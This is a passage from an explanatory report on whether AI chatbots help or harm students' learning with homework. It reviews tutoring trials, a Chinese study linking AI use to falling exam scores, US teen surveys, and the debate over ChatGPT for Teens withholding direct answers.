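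Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students who never had it, on a test that everyone took without it. Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher than students who never had it, which could be chance. The difference between the two tutor groups falls just short of the usual standard for significance, so it is weak evidence that waiting is harmful, but better evidence against assuming that a delay must help. Students who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor became available, whereas those who had it throughout gradually worked it into their reading.

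The tasks were very different, which may explain why free access helped these students and hurt the ones in Turkey. Someone reading about economics can ask a chatbot what a term means and get an explanation, but there is no finished answer to copy in place of understanding the chapter. In Turkey, students had to practise solving the same kinds of problem that were on the exam, and the chatbot could solve them instead. If this explanation is right, withholding answers matters most for worksheets and problem sets. It matters much less when a student is trying to understand a text, and might even be a nuisance.

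Fischer and colleagues found the benefits concentrated among students who knew less about economics at the start but were good at managing their own work. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), which reports two randomised trials in high school physics, found that high achievers benefited more from help on request, while low achievers benefited more when the system recommended material to them. That fits the older finding that students who need help are often poor judges of when to get it.

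### AI help against human help

Trials that compare AI with human tutors mostly find little difference, but they don't test whether guided help works better than direct answers. In the most relevant trial, both the human tutors and the AI guided students instead of giving them solutions.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Students who got a question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, with a person checking each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent. Like GPT Tutor, LearnLM had information about the likely misunderstanding behind each wrong answer.

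| Help after a mistake | Correct on retrying the question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second column is close to a practice score, since students had just discussed the same question with a tutor. The last column is a better measure of learning, and its differences are much smaller. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it outperformed the tutors and were nearly certain that it outperformed the written hints.

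The human checkers approved 74.4% of LearnLM's messages without changes. Their most common reason for editing the rest was pace, at 44.3% of edits. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience, or asked students who had the right answer to explain it when they wanted to move on. One tutor said that students "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question", and Study Mode has no human checker to step in when that happens.

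Other comparisons involve older students. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes the trial by Kestin and colleagues in an undergraduate physics course at Harvard, where students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. The AI tutors, which were given fairly simple prompts, chose what to teach and wrote their own practice problems. The researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching tabs, which makes sense in a test of teaching but leaves out the behavior that worries parents.

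In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with static text help written by ChatGPT or by human tutors, or with no help. Only the ChatGPT group had significantly larger learning gains than the group without help. The difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's help was better.

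### The trials side by side

The results below come from tests taken without AI, and "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Trial | Participants | AI help | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish students, grades 9–11 | GPT-4 giving answers | Notes and textbook | Four 90-minute sessions | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same school | GPT-4 giving hints | Notes and textbook | Four 90-minute sessions | No clear difference |
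| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 US adults | GPT-5 giving answers or hints on request | No AI | About 15 minutes | 71% against 77% |
| OpenAI | Over 300 college students | Study Mode | Web search and videos | 40-minute sessions | About 15% higher in one subject, no clear difference in the other |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 students aged 13 or older | Gemini's Guided Learning, led by teachers | Ordinary lessons | Eight weeks | 0.26 SD higher |
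| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Ordinary AI tools | No AI | One session, with a second test a week later | 0.27 SD higher |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | GPT-4-based tutor, available throughout | Textbook only | 25 minutes | 0.34 SD higher |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 UK students aged 13–15 | LearnLM with human checking | Human tutor | May to June 2025 | 66.2% against 60.7% |

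Only the first two rows come from an experiment that randomly assigned teenagers to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints. The other rows can show that guided help, or AI help generally, improves learning under some conditions. But for a student already using ChatGPT, the relevant comparison is between Study Mode and regular ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not published one.

### From the classroom to homework

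The Turkish students could not leave GPT Tutor because it was the only thing open on their laptops, and a teacher and another staff member were watching. Teenagers at home can press "Show me the answer" or go back to regular ChatGPT, so the benefit of hints depends on how many teenagers keep using them.

Suppose half of the students offered hints at home switch to a chatbot that gives direct answers and lose 5.4 points on the exam, as the GPT Base classes did. If the other half keep using the hints and lose 0.4 points, as the GPT Tutor classes did, the average loss is 2.9 points, so offering hints prevents about half of the harm. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the students who keep using the hints are likely to be those who would have copied least from an ordinary chatbot and been harmed least by it.

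Home also differs from the Turkish classroom in what students would do without a chatbot. In class, the alternative to GPT Base was 90 minutes with a teacher in the room and an exam at the end. At home, it might be a friend's worksheet, an answer site or no homework. Students who would otherwise have copied from somewhere else lose little learning by copying from ChatGPT. For the same reason, hints could help these students more than they did in Turkey, provided the students use them.

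Most of these trials also tested students within minutes or hours. The benefits of homework are supposed to build up over a term, and small losses from copying could add up or disappear once a student revises for an exam. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study that will follow nearly 20,000 students in Estonia, aged 16 to 18, for several months. The students are close to the right age, and the study is long enough to detect slower effects. It would also need a group that uses regular ChatGPT to settle whether withholding answers helps, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention one.

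## How students use chatbots for homework when answers are available

The most detailed evidence on how teenagers use chatbots at home comes from one county in central China, and it suggests that most of them take the chatbots' answers. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. Over that period, the share who had used AI rose from almost none to about 80%. The students chose their own chatbots, mostly general-purpose Chinese ones such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and nobody told them how to use them.

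### Higher homework scores, lower exam scores

The county has more than a million people and an economic output of just under $6,000 per person. In June 2025 its education bureau surveyed roughly 90% of the county's secondary students on their use of AI, including when they had started. The researchers matched the replies to homework and exam records.

Students did their weekly homework through an online system that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment. They took closed-book exams in every subject each month. At the end of grades 9 and 12, they took the provincial entrance exams for high school and university.

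Strömberg and colleagues express scores as a percentage of the average among students who had not yet started using AI. If that average were 70 marks, a 20% fall would mean losing 14 marks.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of AI use | Time since the student started |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 18% higher | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per assignment | 19 minutes less, from about 64 | 6 to 10 months |
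| Monthly exam score | 20% lower | 6 to 10 months |
| High school entrance exam | 24% lower | Two years or more |
| University entrance exam | 18% lower | Two years or more |

*A better way for families to use ChatGPT for teens* (Meredith, 2026) described this study to US newspaper readers a week after ChatGPT for Teens launched. The column reports the homework and monthly exam results correctly, but says that scores on university entrance exams later fell by about the same amount. Only students who had used AI for at least two years had a drop that large. Across all users, the average loss on each entrance exam was about 7%.

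The average is smaller partly because entrance exams cover several years of material and many students had started using AI only recently. A student who started in January 2025 had learned most of that material without AI. The two-year estimates are less certain than the monthly results because they are based on students who had started by mid-2023, when few in the county used AI.

Monthly exam scores fell most in social sciences such as politics and geography, by 27% on average. They fell by about 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Most experiments with chatbots have been in maths, programming and foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where scores fall most.

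Students in the top third before they used AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for the bottom third. This fits learning research, which predicts that stronger students lose more by copying.

### Whether AI use caused the fall

Students who use AI may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing their exam scores could mislead. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in scores instead, a method called difference-in-differences. For students who started using AI in month *g*, the estimated effect in a later month *t* is

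(users' score in *t* − users' score in *g* − 1) − (non-users' score in *t* − non-users' score in *g* − 1).

The non-users are students who had not used AI by June 2025. Suppose a hard exam lowers everyone's score by 5. If users go from 100 to 75 and non-users from 100 to 95, the estimated effect is −25 − (−5) = −20. Comparing the changes in scores removes the effect of the hard exam and any lasting difference in ability between the two groups.

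Comparing users with non-users would not remove the effect of a change in a student's own life, such as illness or a loss of interest in school, which might lead a teenager both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. But before users started, their scores had moved in step with non-users' scores and differed by only about 0.2%. Only five non-users in the whole sample had scores that fell by more than 20% over six months. Most students did not yet use AI in 2022 and 2023, so if illness or loss of interest often caused falls this large, the records from those years should contain many more of them.

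Teachers write the monthly exams and might have made them easier as their classes got worse. Strömberg and colleagues therefore checked exams that were the same across the county, and found a similar loss of about 23%. They also found no sign that non-users did worse when more of their classmates used AI.

The start dates are less reliable because students reported them afterwards. Teachers told students to check the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers couldn't see who did. Scores didn't start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had often given dates that were too late. It is harder to rule out that some students dated their AI use from when their marks began to slip. That mistake could make the falls seem to follow AI use more closely than they did, but it wouldn't explain why almost all the large falls were among users.

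Students who reported up to an hour of AI use a week lost about 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. This pattern is consistent with AI use causing the losses, but it could also arise if students who were losing interest in school used AI more. It is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison over time.

The effect is surprisingly large. A 20% fall in the average monthly score equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. Averaging seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, which makes the effect look larger when measured in standard deviations. But even in maths alone, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, about four times the loss among Turkish students whose chatbot gave answers. Strömberg and colleagues emphasise that the losses in the two studies are similar in percentage terms,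 at roughly 20% and 17%.

Months of copying could well do more harm than four classroom sessions, but a loss this large in ordinary schools should be confirmed elsewhere before anyone relies on the exact figure. The evidence that AI use lowered scores is much stronger than the evidence that it would lower them by a fifth in another country.

The harm may also be shrinking. The loss among students who had used AI for five months fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar decline when they followed one group of early users, so the change doesn't come only from different students taking up AI. Perhaps students or teachers were adapting.

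### Homework finished too quickly

Strömberg and colleagues inferred how students used AI from how long their homework took, because they had no chat logs. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who spent longer did better on both homework and exams.

More than half of AI users finished their homework in 20 to 50 minutes. They scored about what the chatbots would have earned on similar problems, but did extremely poorly on exams. Strömberg and colleagues call this "homework outsourcing" and define it as finishing in less than 50 minutes. By this measure, 58% of all users outsourced their homework, as did 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months. Half of these longer-term users finished in under 45 minutes.

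The 81% figure counts students who fell under the 50-minute cutoff, not students who asked for direct answers, so it would include a student who got one good explanation and then worked quickly. There can't be many such students, though, or the group's exam scores would be better.

The remaining longer-term users spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework. They scored about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, but their homework scores were higher, so they were probably using AI for homework. They had been roughly average students before they started using it, which makes it less likely that they kept up in exams simply because they were more able. Some may have had guided help. Others may have done the work themselves and used a chatbot to check it, which would look the same in these records.

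Making everyone spend 50 minutes would not necessarily solve the problem. Strömberg and colleagues warn that the slower students may have had stricter parents or known more about learning with AI. They also calculate that users saved only two to three hours of homework a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% fall in exam scores. They suspect that students who outsourced their weekend homework did the same with smaller tasks during the week.

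Parents and teachers could easily miss this. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores tended to go with lower exam scores, so excellent homework could be a bad sign. Each teacher usually saw only one subject, and a fall this large in one subject is not very unusual even without AI. Because scores declined over about six months, students may not have connected the decline with the chatbot.

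### What American teenagers report

Similar records for American teenagers would be more relevant to ChatGPT for Teens, but the Pew Research Center has survey answers instead. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, which had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Pew ran the survey in September and October 2025, about two months after Study Mode launched and ten months before ChatGPT for Teens.

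The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that 54% of teens had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. It also reports that in 2024, Pew found that 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The newer question covers every chatbot, so some of the increase comes from the wording.

Research was the most common task. Teenagers could name more than one, and 48% had used a chatbot to help research a topic, 43% to help solve a maths problem and 35% to edit something they had written.

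Most students who used chatbots for schoolwork used them for only part of it, but nearly one in five used them for all or most of it. Of all students, 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little. The share who did all or most of it this way was higher in poorer households.

None of these responses distinguishes guided help from direct answers. A teenager who asks why 3(x − 2) becomes 3x − 6 has had help with a maths problem, and so has one who photographs the worksheet and copies the result. The question about usefulness doesn't distinguish them either. About half of all teenagers said chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful "for completing their schoolwork", which could include having the chatbot do the work for them.

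Of the teenagers surveyed, 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, including 34% who thought it happened extremely or very often. Another 14% said it happened rarely or never, and 15% weren't sure. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% thought cheating happened regularly.

These are impressions of other students. McClain and colleagues did not report how many teenagers had themselves cheated or which uses they considered acceptable. A few well-known cheats could lead a whole class to say that cheating happens often. Teenagers who use chatbots might know more about what their classmates do, or assume their classmates behave as they do.

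Teenagers also have to decide for themselves what counts as cheating. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week (2026) that both students and teachers find it hard to say where appropriate use ends. A teacher might consider it cheating to have a chatbot rewrite a clumsy paragraph, even if the student thinks of it as editing.

Pew's survey of the same teenagers' parents suggests that many families won't turn on Study Mode. While 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, only 51% of parents thought their teen did, and 28% didn't know. A parent who doesn't know that a teenager uses ChatGPT is unlikely to link accounts and schedule Study Hours. In addition, 58% of parents said they would be comfortable with their teen using AI for help with schoolwork.

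### OpenAI's figures on teenagers

OpenAI can see which teenagers open Study Mode and what they ask for, but its published figures mostly don't cover this. OpenAI said in July 2026 that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT used it for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity" in a single week. These categories are so broad that they might include looking up a bus timetable as well as spending an hour on algebra.

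OpenAI says that more than a quarter of messages from American users aged 18 to 24 were about learning, tutoring and schoolwork. The teen figure is a share of users, not messages, so comparing the two can't show whether teenagers use ChatGPT more for school than young adults do.

OpenAI published its first report on teen use on 7 October 2026, presenting it as an account of early progress on ChatGPT for Teens, including how teenagers were using the learning tools. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which carried a Reuters account of the report.

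Session length reveals little about how students use chatbots for homework, though short sessions may reassure parents who worry about compulsive use. Copying takes less time than learning, and a teenager could get answers to several worksheets in 15 minutes. In the Chinese county, the students who finished fastest learned the least.

OpenAI also said that users with access to the teen version sent more education-related messages and used tools such as Study Mode and the learning visualizations. The Reuters account doesn't include the size of the increase or how OpenAI measured it. If the company compared August with October, the start of the school year could explain much of the increase. A comparison with similar teenagers who were still waiting for the teen version would be more convincing.

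Even a fair comparison of message counts could exaggerate the share of students who choose guided help, because Study Mode's questions lead students to send more messages. Suppose 100 students each bring one problem to ChatGPT. Ninety send one message each asking for the answer, while ten use Study Mode and send ten messages each. Study Mode then accounts for 100 of the 190 messages, or 53%, although only 10% of the students used it. Education-related messages presumably also include requests for finished essays.

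### How many students accept guided help

Neither OpenAI's July post nor the Reuters account of its October report gives the share of teenagers who use Study Mode, or how often a homework reminder leads a teenager to use it. Those figures would still not show how long students stay in Study Mode, which they can leave a minute after entering.

The Youth AI Safety Institute saw the reminder in 91% of its test runs. If it appears that often for real requests, a share *f* of students follow it into Study Mode, and a share *k* of those stay until they have done the work, then guided help replaces a direct answer in 0.91 × *f* × *k* of cases. With invented values of 20% for *f* and 50% for *k*, that is about 9%. Showing the reminder every time would raise this only to 10%, so what students do after seeing it matters far more.

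OpenAI can measure how teenagers respond to homework reminders, because it has measured responses to another reminder. ChatGPT for Teens suggests a break after long use, and in nearly half of the conversations where this happened, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, Geo News reported. Many of those chats might have ended anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many users stopped because of the reminder. But a similar count of teenagers who opened Study Mode within five minutes of a homework reminder would be a useful start.

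In the Chinese study, Strömberg and colleagues write that tutoring tools designed to limit outsourcing already exist in China, often free or at low cost, but that most students in the county did not choose them. This is indirect evidence that students may not seek out a tutor just because one is available. Study Mode may do better, because accepting a suggestion in an app that is already open takes less effort than finding and installing a separate tool.

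Many learners in earlier studies also preferred answers, including most adults who had a chatbot in the American fractions experiment and many students using geometry software. Students in Sierra Leone asked for solutions less often as the weeks went on, but they had a teacher in the room and a chatbot that rarely gave them solutions.

### Switching to another chatbot

A student who dislikes the homework reminder can leave ChatGPT for another chatbot. The Chinese study shows that other products can easily meet the demand when one chatbot is unavailable. ChatGPT was banned in mainland China, yet about 80% of the students used AI, and a few reached ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that can get around such blocks. These students weren't reacting to a chatbot that had declined to do their homework, so their behaviour can't show how many American teenagers would switch.

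Switching would also distort OpenAI's measurements. If a teenager closes ChatGPT after seeing the homework reminder, OpenAI's records look the same whether the teenager then writes the essay alone or gets it from another chatbot. If OpenAI counted every chat that ended after a homework reminder as a success, as it seems to do with break reminders, a reminder that drove students to a competitor would appear effective.

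Chat logs can show what students asked for in one product, and whether and how soon they left Study Mode, but not what they did in other apps. School records like those in China can capture the effect of every chatbot a student uses and link it to exam results, but they don't include the conversations. Surveys are the easiest way to ask about switching, and they can also include teenagers who use no chatbot or have signed up as adults. However, students may not remember or admit how much they copied.

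OpenAI's figures are the only source for some basic facts, such as how many teenagers see the homework reminder, but OpenAI decides which figures to publish and how to define them. It could make them much more informative by withholding the reminder from a random group of teenagers for a few weeks. If those who saw the reminder used Study Mode more, OpenAI could attribute the difference to the reminder. It would still have to ask teenagers who didn't use Study Mode whether they had gone elsewhere for the answer.

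## Students who have no help at home

Some teenagers ask a chatbot about homework because nobody at home can help them. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT for Teens quotes Racquel Gibson, a high school maths teacher in Miami, as saying that "not every student has someone at home who can help when they get stuck". Gibson says that AI with the right guardrails can help fill that gap by guiding students step by step and helping them understand their mistakes. She thinks this could matter most to students who want to succeed but don't always know what to do next.

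Gibson says the homework reminder provides this guidance, but the reminder only suggests Study Mode. Her statement, which OpenAI chose for an announcement, is an argument for the product rather than evidence that it works.

Laura Yeager, the Oklahoma principal, told Weldon that the teen version could help students whose parents are at work or don't know the material. Annie, the Alabama student Weldon interviewed, thought it would be especially useful to students without a tutor. Nobody in her family speaks Spanish, so she uses ChatGPT to practise writing and speaking it and to ask about grammar. ChatGPT can explain a rule in more detail if she doesn't understand it the first time.

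Annie wants to learn Spanish, and ChatGPT can give her practice and explanations without doing her work for her. A student with a dull worksheet due in the morning may have just as little help at home but use ChatGPT very differently. Yeager limited her prediction to "highly motivated students," who she said could benefit greatly.

### How many students lack help

Gibson is right that many students have no help. In 2019, about 24% of American high school students who did homework got no help with it from an adult at home, compared with 4.5% of those in eighth grade or below. These figures are from *Percentage of elementary and secondary school students who do homework* (2022), published by NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. Many families therefore stop helping at about the age when teenagers can start using ChatGPT.

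The table gives the figures for high school students by family income. The poverty line that year was about $26,000 for a family of four with two children.

| Family income | No help | Help less than once a week | Help at least once a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the poverty line | 27.3% | 32.8% | 39.9% |
| Somewhat above it | 25.2% | 42.4% | 32.5% |
| Higher | 23.0% | 46.1% | 30.9% |

Poor students were slightly more likely than students from better-off families to get no help, but the four-point gap could be due to chance. They were also more likely to get help every week. Since most American families live above the poverty line, most students without help do too.

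Some students who get no help don't need any. Students taking Advanced Placement classes, which teach college-level material, were more likely than other students to get none (26.8% against 22.1%). But some of these AP students may get no help because their parents never studied calculus. NCES counted how often adults helped, but a parent who helps every week may still explain the maths badly.

*Homework a Struggle for Many Parents* (Reid, 2013) reported on a poll of roughly 300 parents, nearly half of whom said they struggled to help with homework. Their reasons were not understanding the subject (46.5%), the child not wanting their help (almost a third), and being too busy (21.9%). These figures add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of the parents who struggled. If so, only about 23% of all parents polled said they didn't understand the subject.

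Sixty percent of parents with children in eighth grade or below said homework was a struggle, according to Education Week's *More Parents Troubled by Children's Homework* (2014). A third said they didn't understand the subject. Parents of high school students probably find it even harder, because the material is more advanced.

Language can be an obstacle even for parents who have time and know the subject. EdSurge's *Teachers Say Parental Engagement Can Make or Break Efforts* (2025) notes that some parents struggle to understand classwork because they aren't fluent in English. Neither these parents nor those who left school before learning algebra can easily explain why 3(x − 2) becomes 3x − 6.

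Better-off families are more likely to look for help outside the home. EdTrust's *Parent Poll Highlights Concerns About Math Education and Access to Opportunities* reports that a third of Massachusetts parents had sought extra maths support outside school, including 38% of high-income parents and 25% of low-income parents. Among parents of multilingual learners, 61% had done so.

Tutoring was the most common kind of support, sought by 45% of the parents who had looked for any, or about 15% of all parents. Some of these parents may not have found a tutor they could afford, so the income gap in actual tutoring may be wider than the gap in seeking it. Families that can't pay for a tutor can still use Study Mode, which is available on ChatGPT's Free plan.

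### Chatbot use by family income

Poorer teenagers use chatbots for more of their schoolwork. According to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, 20% of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share is similar in households earning $30,000 to $75,000, but falls to 7% in households earning more.

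Among young people who use AI, family income makes little difference to whether they use it for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 83% in households with under $50,000 had used it for schoolwork, compared with 87% in households with $100,000 or more. The survey also asked all the children whom they would turn to first for homework help if they had the choice, and 24% in the lower-income group and 23% in the higher-income group chose a chatbot. Poorer children therefore don't seem to prefer chatbots to people, though the question didn't establish whether they had an adult to ask.

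Gibson suggests that poorer teenagers lack other help, which could explain why they use chatbots for more of their work. But the Pew figures would look the same if these teenagers were copying more answers. Teenagers of all backgrounds use AI both to get help and to copy answers. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) found that, among those who used AI for schoolwork, 25% said they used its answers unchanged and 77% said they got help without direct answers.

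Heavier reliance on AI may be a concern in poorer families. In the survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, Common Sense Media found at least one sign of dependency on AI in 34% of users from households with incomes under $50,000, compared with 22% of users from households with incomes of $100,000 or more.

Among children who use AI, those who struggle at school use it for schoolwork more often. Of those who found maths hard, 55% did so at least weekly, compared with 46% of the others. Using it at least weekly was also more common among those who found it hard to keep working on something challenging (55%) than among those who didn't (45%). Many of the students who use chatbots most for schoolwork may therefore find it hard to persist through a series of hints.

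### Staying stuck after several hints

Suppose a student still believes, after three hints, that the 3 in 3(x − 2) multiplies only the x. Some students can ask a parent to explain, but those with nobody to ask may keep guessing, give up or get the answer elsewhere. Withholding the answer could therefore do the most harm to the students Gibson wants to help.

The earlier calculation of when a tutor should ask for a step and when it should show it helps explain why. With its made-up values, asking was worthwhile if the student had more than a 50% chance of getting the step right, or more than 20% if a clear explanation followed each failed attempt. A parent can give that explanation. So if two students each have a 30% chance, the tutor should ask the one whose parent can help and show the step to the other. If the chatbot explains mistakes as well as the parent would, it can ask both.

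The student also has to understand the explanation. Study Mode's 2025 instructions set a tenth-grade level by default, which could be too hard for a 13-year-old who reads below grade level. A parent would probably notice the confusion and try simpler words. A student working alone can ask ChatGPT to do the same, but first has to realise that the wording is the problem.

ChatGPT's replies to teenagers may also have become harder to read. The Youth AI Safety Institute compared replies to the same mental health prompts before and after the launch. The later replies were about half as long, but their average reading level rose from grade 8.1 to 9.7 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates difficulty from sentence length and syllables per word. Replies about algebra may have changed differently, and the scale doesn't measure whether a student would follow the maths.

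### Weaker students in the trials

The evidence on how weaker students respond to guided help is mixed. Socratic dialogue eased frustration most for people with low starting scores, but some students in the UK trial lost patience with LearnLM's questions.

In the Berlin experiment, the beginners who gained most were those who managed their own work well, which supports Yeager's point about motivation. A student who knows little and also manages their time badly may need outside help, such as the recommended material given to low achievers in the physics trials.

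In Strömberg and colleagues' Chinese records, exam scores fell less among weaker AI users than among stronger ones, which complicates the claim that weaker students have the most to lose. If most of that loss came from copying, direct answers harmed the weaker students' scores less. Their scores still fell a lot, though, and they were probably less able to absorb the loss.

All of these results group students by their earlier scores or study habits. Neither reliably indicates family income, so the results can't show how guided help affects students from poorer families. The Sierra Leone trial found gains in a low-income country, but those students had a teacher and a partner beside them.

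### Settings that depend on a parent

A parent who can't help with algebra could still use Study Hours. Choosing the times takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the subject, and the parent doesn't have to be at home when the hours begin. Study Hours may be the most practical of ChatGPT's parental settings for a family whose adults work in the evening.

To set Study Hours for a teenager, a parent has to know that the teenager uses ChatGPT, link the accounts and find the setting. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that teenagers without a linked parent have to set Study Hours themselves. Teenagers who keep putting homework off would gain more from a schedule than those who have already decided to study, but they are less likely to set one.

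Teenagers can also easily get around the Study Hours a parent schedules. During those hours, ChatGPT puts "@study" at the start of each message, and the institute's testers could return to regular ChatGPT by deleting it once in a chat. Linking accounts doesn't let parents read chats, so a parent at work would not notice a teenager copying out an essay, as a parent at home might.

Few families may end up using Study Hours. Torney and Radesky argue from experience with social media that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. They give no adoption rate, and on launch day they said they still needed to know how many ChatGPT accounts were linked.

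Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds gives only a rough idea of how many families might use the controls. Among the children who used AI, 41% said no parent had talked to them about using it safely. Linking accounts and setting a schedule takes more effort than talking, so the share of families using Study Hours is probably well below the 59% who have had that conversation.

### What would help these students

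A student with nobody to ask should be able to get a full worked solution after making a real attempt, which could be a single line of working such as 3x − 2 = 2x + 5. The chatbot could first use a numerical example to explain any mistake in that line, then solve a similar equation. If the student is still stuck, it could solve the original equation and give the student a new one to solve without hints.

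Research on worked examples and on hints in Cognitive Tutors supports most of these steps individually. The new equation is for practice, but a student could still hand in the first solution and close the chat.

Pisan's tutor is stricter, because only the instructor can unlock the full solution. That makes sense in a university course, where students can ask the instructor, but a teenager working at nine in the evening might have to wait until the next day. A fair trial for students at home would give one group only hints and the other a worked solution after two attempts, then test both groups a week later without the chatbot. Researchers should report the results separately for students who say that no adult helps them.

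A chatbot could also refer a stuck student to a teacher. It might suggest leaving one problem until morning and write a short note about where the student got stuck, from which the teacher would learn more than from a blank or copied worksheet. Yeager told Weldon that students need to hear another person work through difficult ideas. The classroom trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria offer some indirect support because both combined a chatbot with teachers, but neither tested having a chatbot refer students to a teacher for help with homework.

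In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 teenagers, 26% said they usually asked a teacher or parent first when they were stuck, while only 10% went first to an AI tool. The organisation advises teachers and parents to tell students they are available to help, so that asking feels easier. The advice is sensible, but the survey didn't test whether it works.

School rules could discourage students from showing a teacher what a chatbot wrote. In the same survey, 23% said their school banned AI, and 35% didn't know or understand the school's rules. A teacher who wants students to bring in these notes would have to make clear that they won't get into trouble.

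For some students, changing the form of an explanation might help more than adding hints. Of the teenagers with a formal school plan for a disability or other learning need, 44% had adjusted an AI tool to suit how they learn, compared with 34% of those without a plan. Adjustments could include having the tool read text aloud or translate it. This shows that students want such features, but not that they learn more with them. Translation might also let parents help with homework. If ChatGPT translated the worksheet, a mother who knows algebra but reads only Spanish could explain the bracket herself.

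## The dispute over refusing homework requests

The teachers, researchers and child-safety groups who have commented on ChatGPT for Teens mostly want students to do their own homework. They disagree about whether a chatbot should require this, and how strictly. Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance technology writer, argued that it should in an August 2026 TechRadar article, *Not every student has someone at home who can help*. The headline quotes Racquel Gibson, a Miami teacher.

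### Schwartz's argument

Schwartz doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Chatbots tend to do too much. Schwartz writes that AI is usually "slanted toward being overly helpful", which undercuts what students learn from research and effort even when they mean well.
2. Teenagers won't always hold back. He calls it absurd to give them ChatGPT and assume that they will always use it ethically and to learn.
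3. The product should therefore set a limit, by recognising a request to do homework and steering the student towards working it out.
4. This is better than a ban, because a teenager stuck on algebra at 10:30 at night, or one who can't afford a tutor, can still get help with the problem.

He says guardrails matter only if they hold up "when a determined teenager starts rattling them", and he expects ChatGPT to become more useful in the long run if OpenAI can make the behaviour reliable.

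With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed every assignment in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test after the launch. *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (De Bruyckere, 2026) reports that with Study Mode on, the results for the two accounts moved in opposite directions. The share of assignments that ChatGPT completed fell from 70% before the launch to 18% after it on the 13-year-old's account, but rose from 0% to 88% on the 17-year-old's. If each account was given 40 assignments, which would fit these percentages, ChatGPT completed 28 of 80 before the launch and 42 of 80 after it. De Bruyckere, who writes about education research, identifies the "Show me the answer" option as the weak spot and finds it ironic that a feature meant to prevent shortcuts contains one.

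Schwartz's argument supports a chatbot that OpenAI has not yet built. Even before the institute published its results, he called the homework reminder only "a gesture in the right direction".

His claim that chatbots do too much is well supported. In the study of students using a language model for course assignments, more than half of the model's replies were complete solutions. The claim also weakens the case for leaving chatbots as they are, because developers have already decided how readily chatbots do people's work.

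Schwartz's claim about teenagers is true as worded, but it is only that they won't *always* hold back. Fowler, in *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, reports that 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use AI for schoolwork, and that 63% of those, or about 44% of all teenagers that age, use it to get answers instead of working them out themselves. However, 35% of those who use AI for schoolwork said they fix or improve its answers with what they already know, which takes some thought.

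Some teenagers also learn restraint on their own. Michigan Public (2025) carried an interview with Munkhbaatar, a Sacramento student who at 14 used ChatGPT "for almost everything, like math problems". He was delighted at first, then noticed that it gave him answers without taking him through the process of learning. Many students may never notice this, as the Turkish students who copied answers did not think they had learned less. Still, a limit on direct answers that suits habitual copiers could irritate students like Munkhbaatar without helping them.

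Lack of restraint isn't the only reason students ask for answers. Fowler suggests that parents ask whether a class is moving too fast, or whether their child feels like a burden when asking for help. If the class is moving too fast, refusing to give the answer doesn't address the cause unless the chatbot also explains what the student missed.

### Whether the limit belongs in the product

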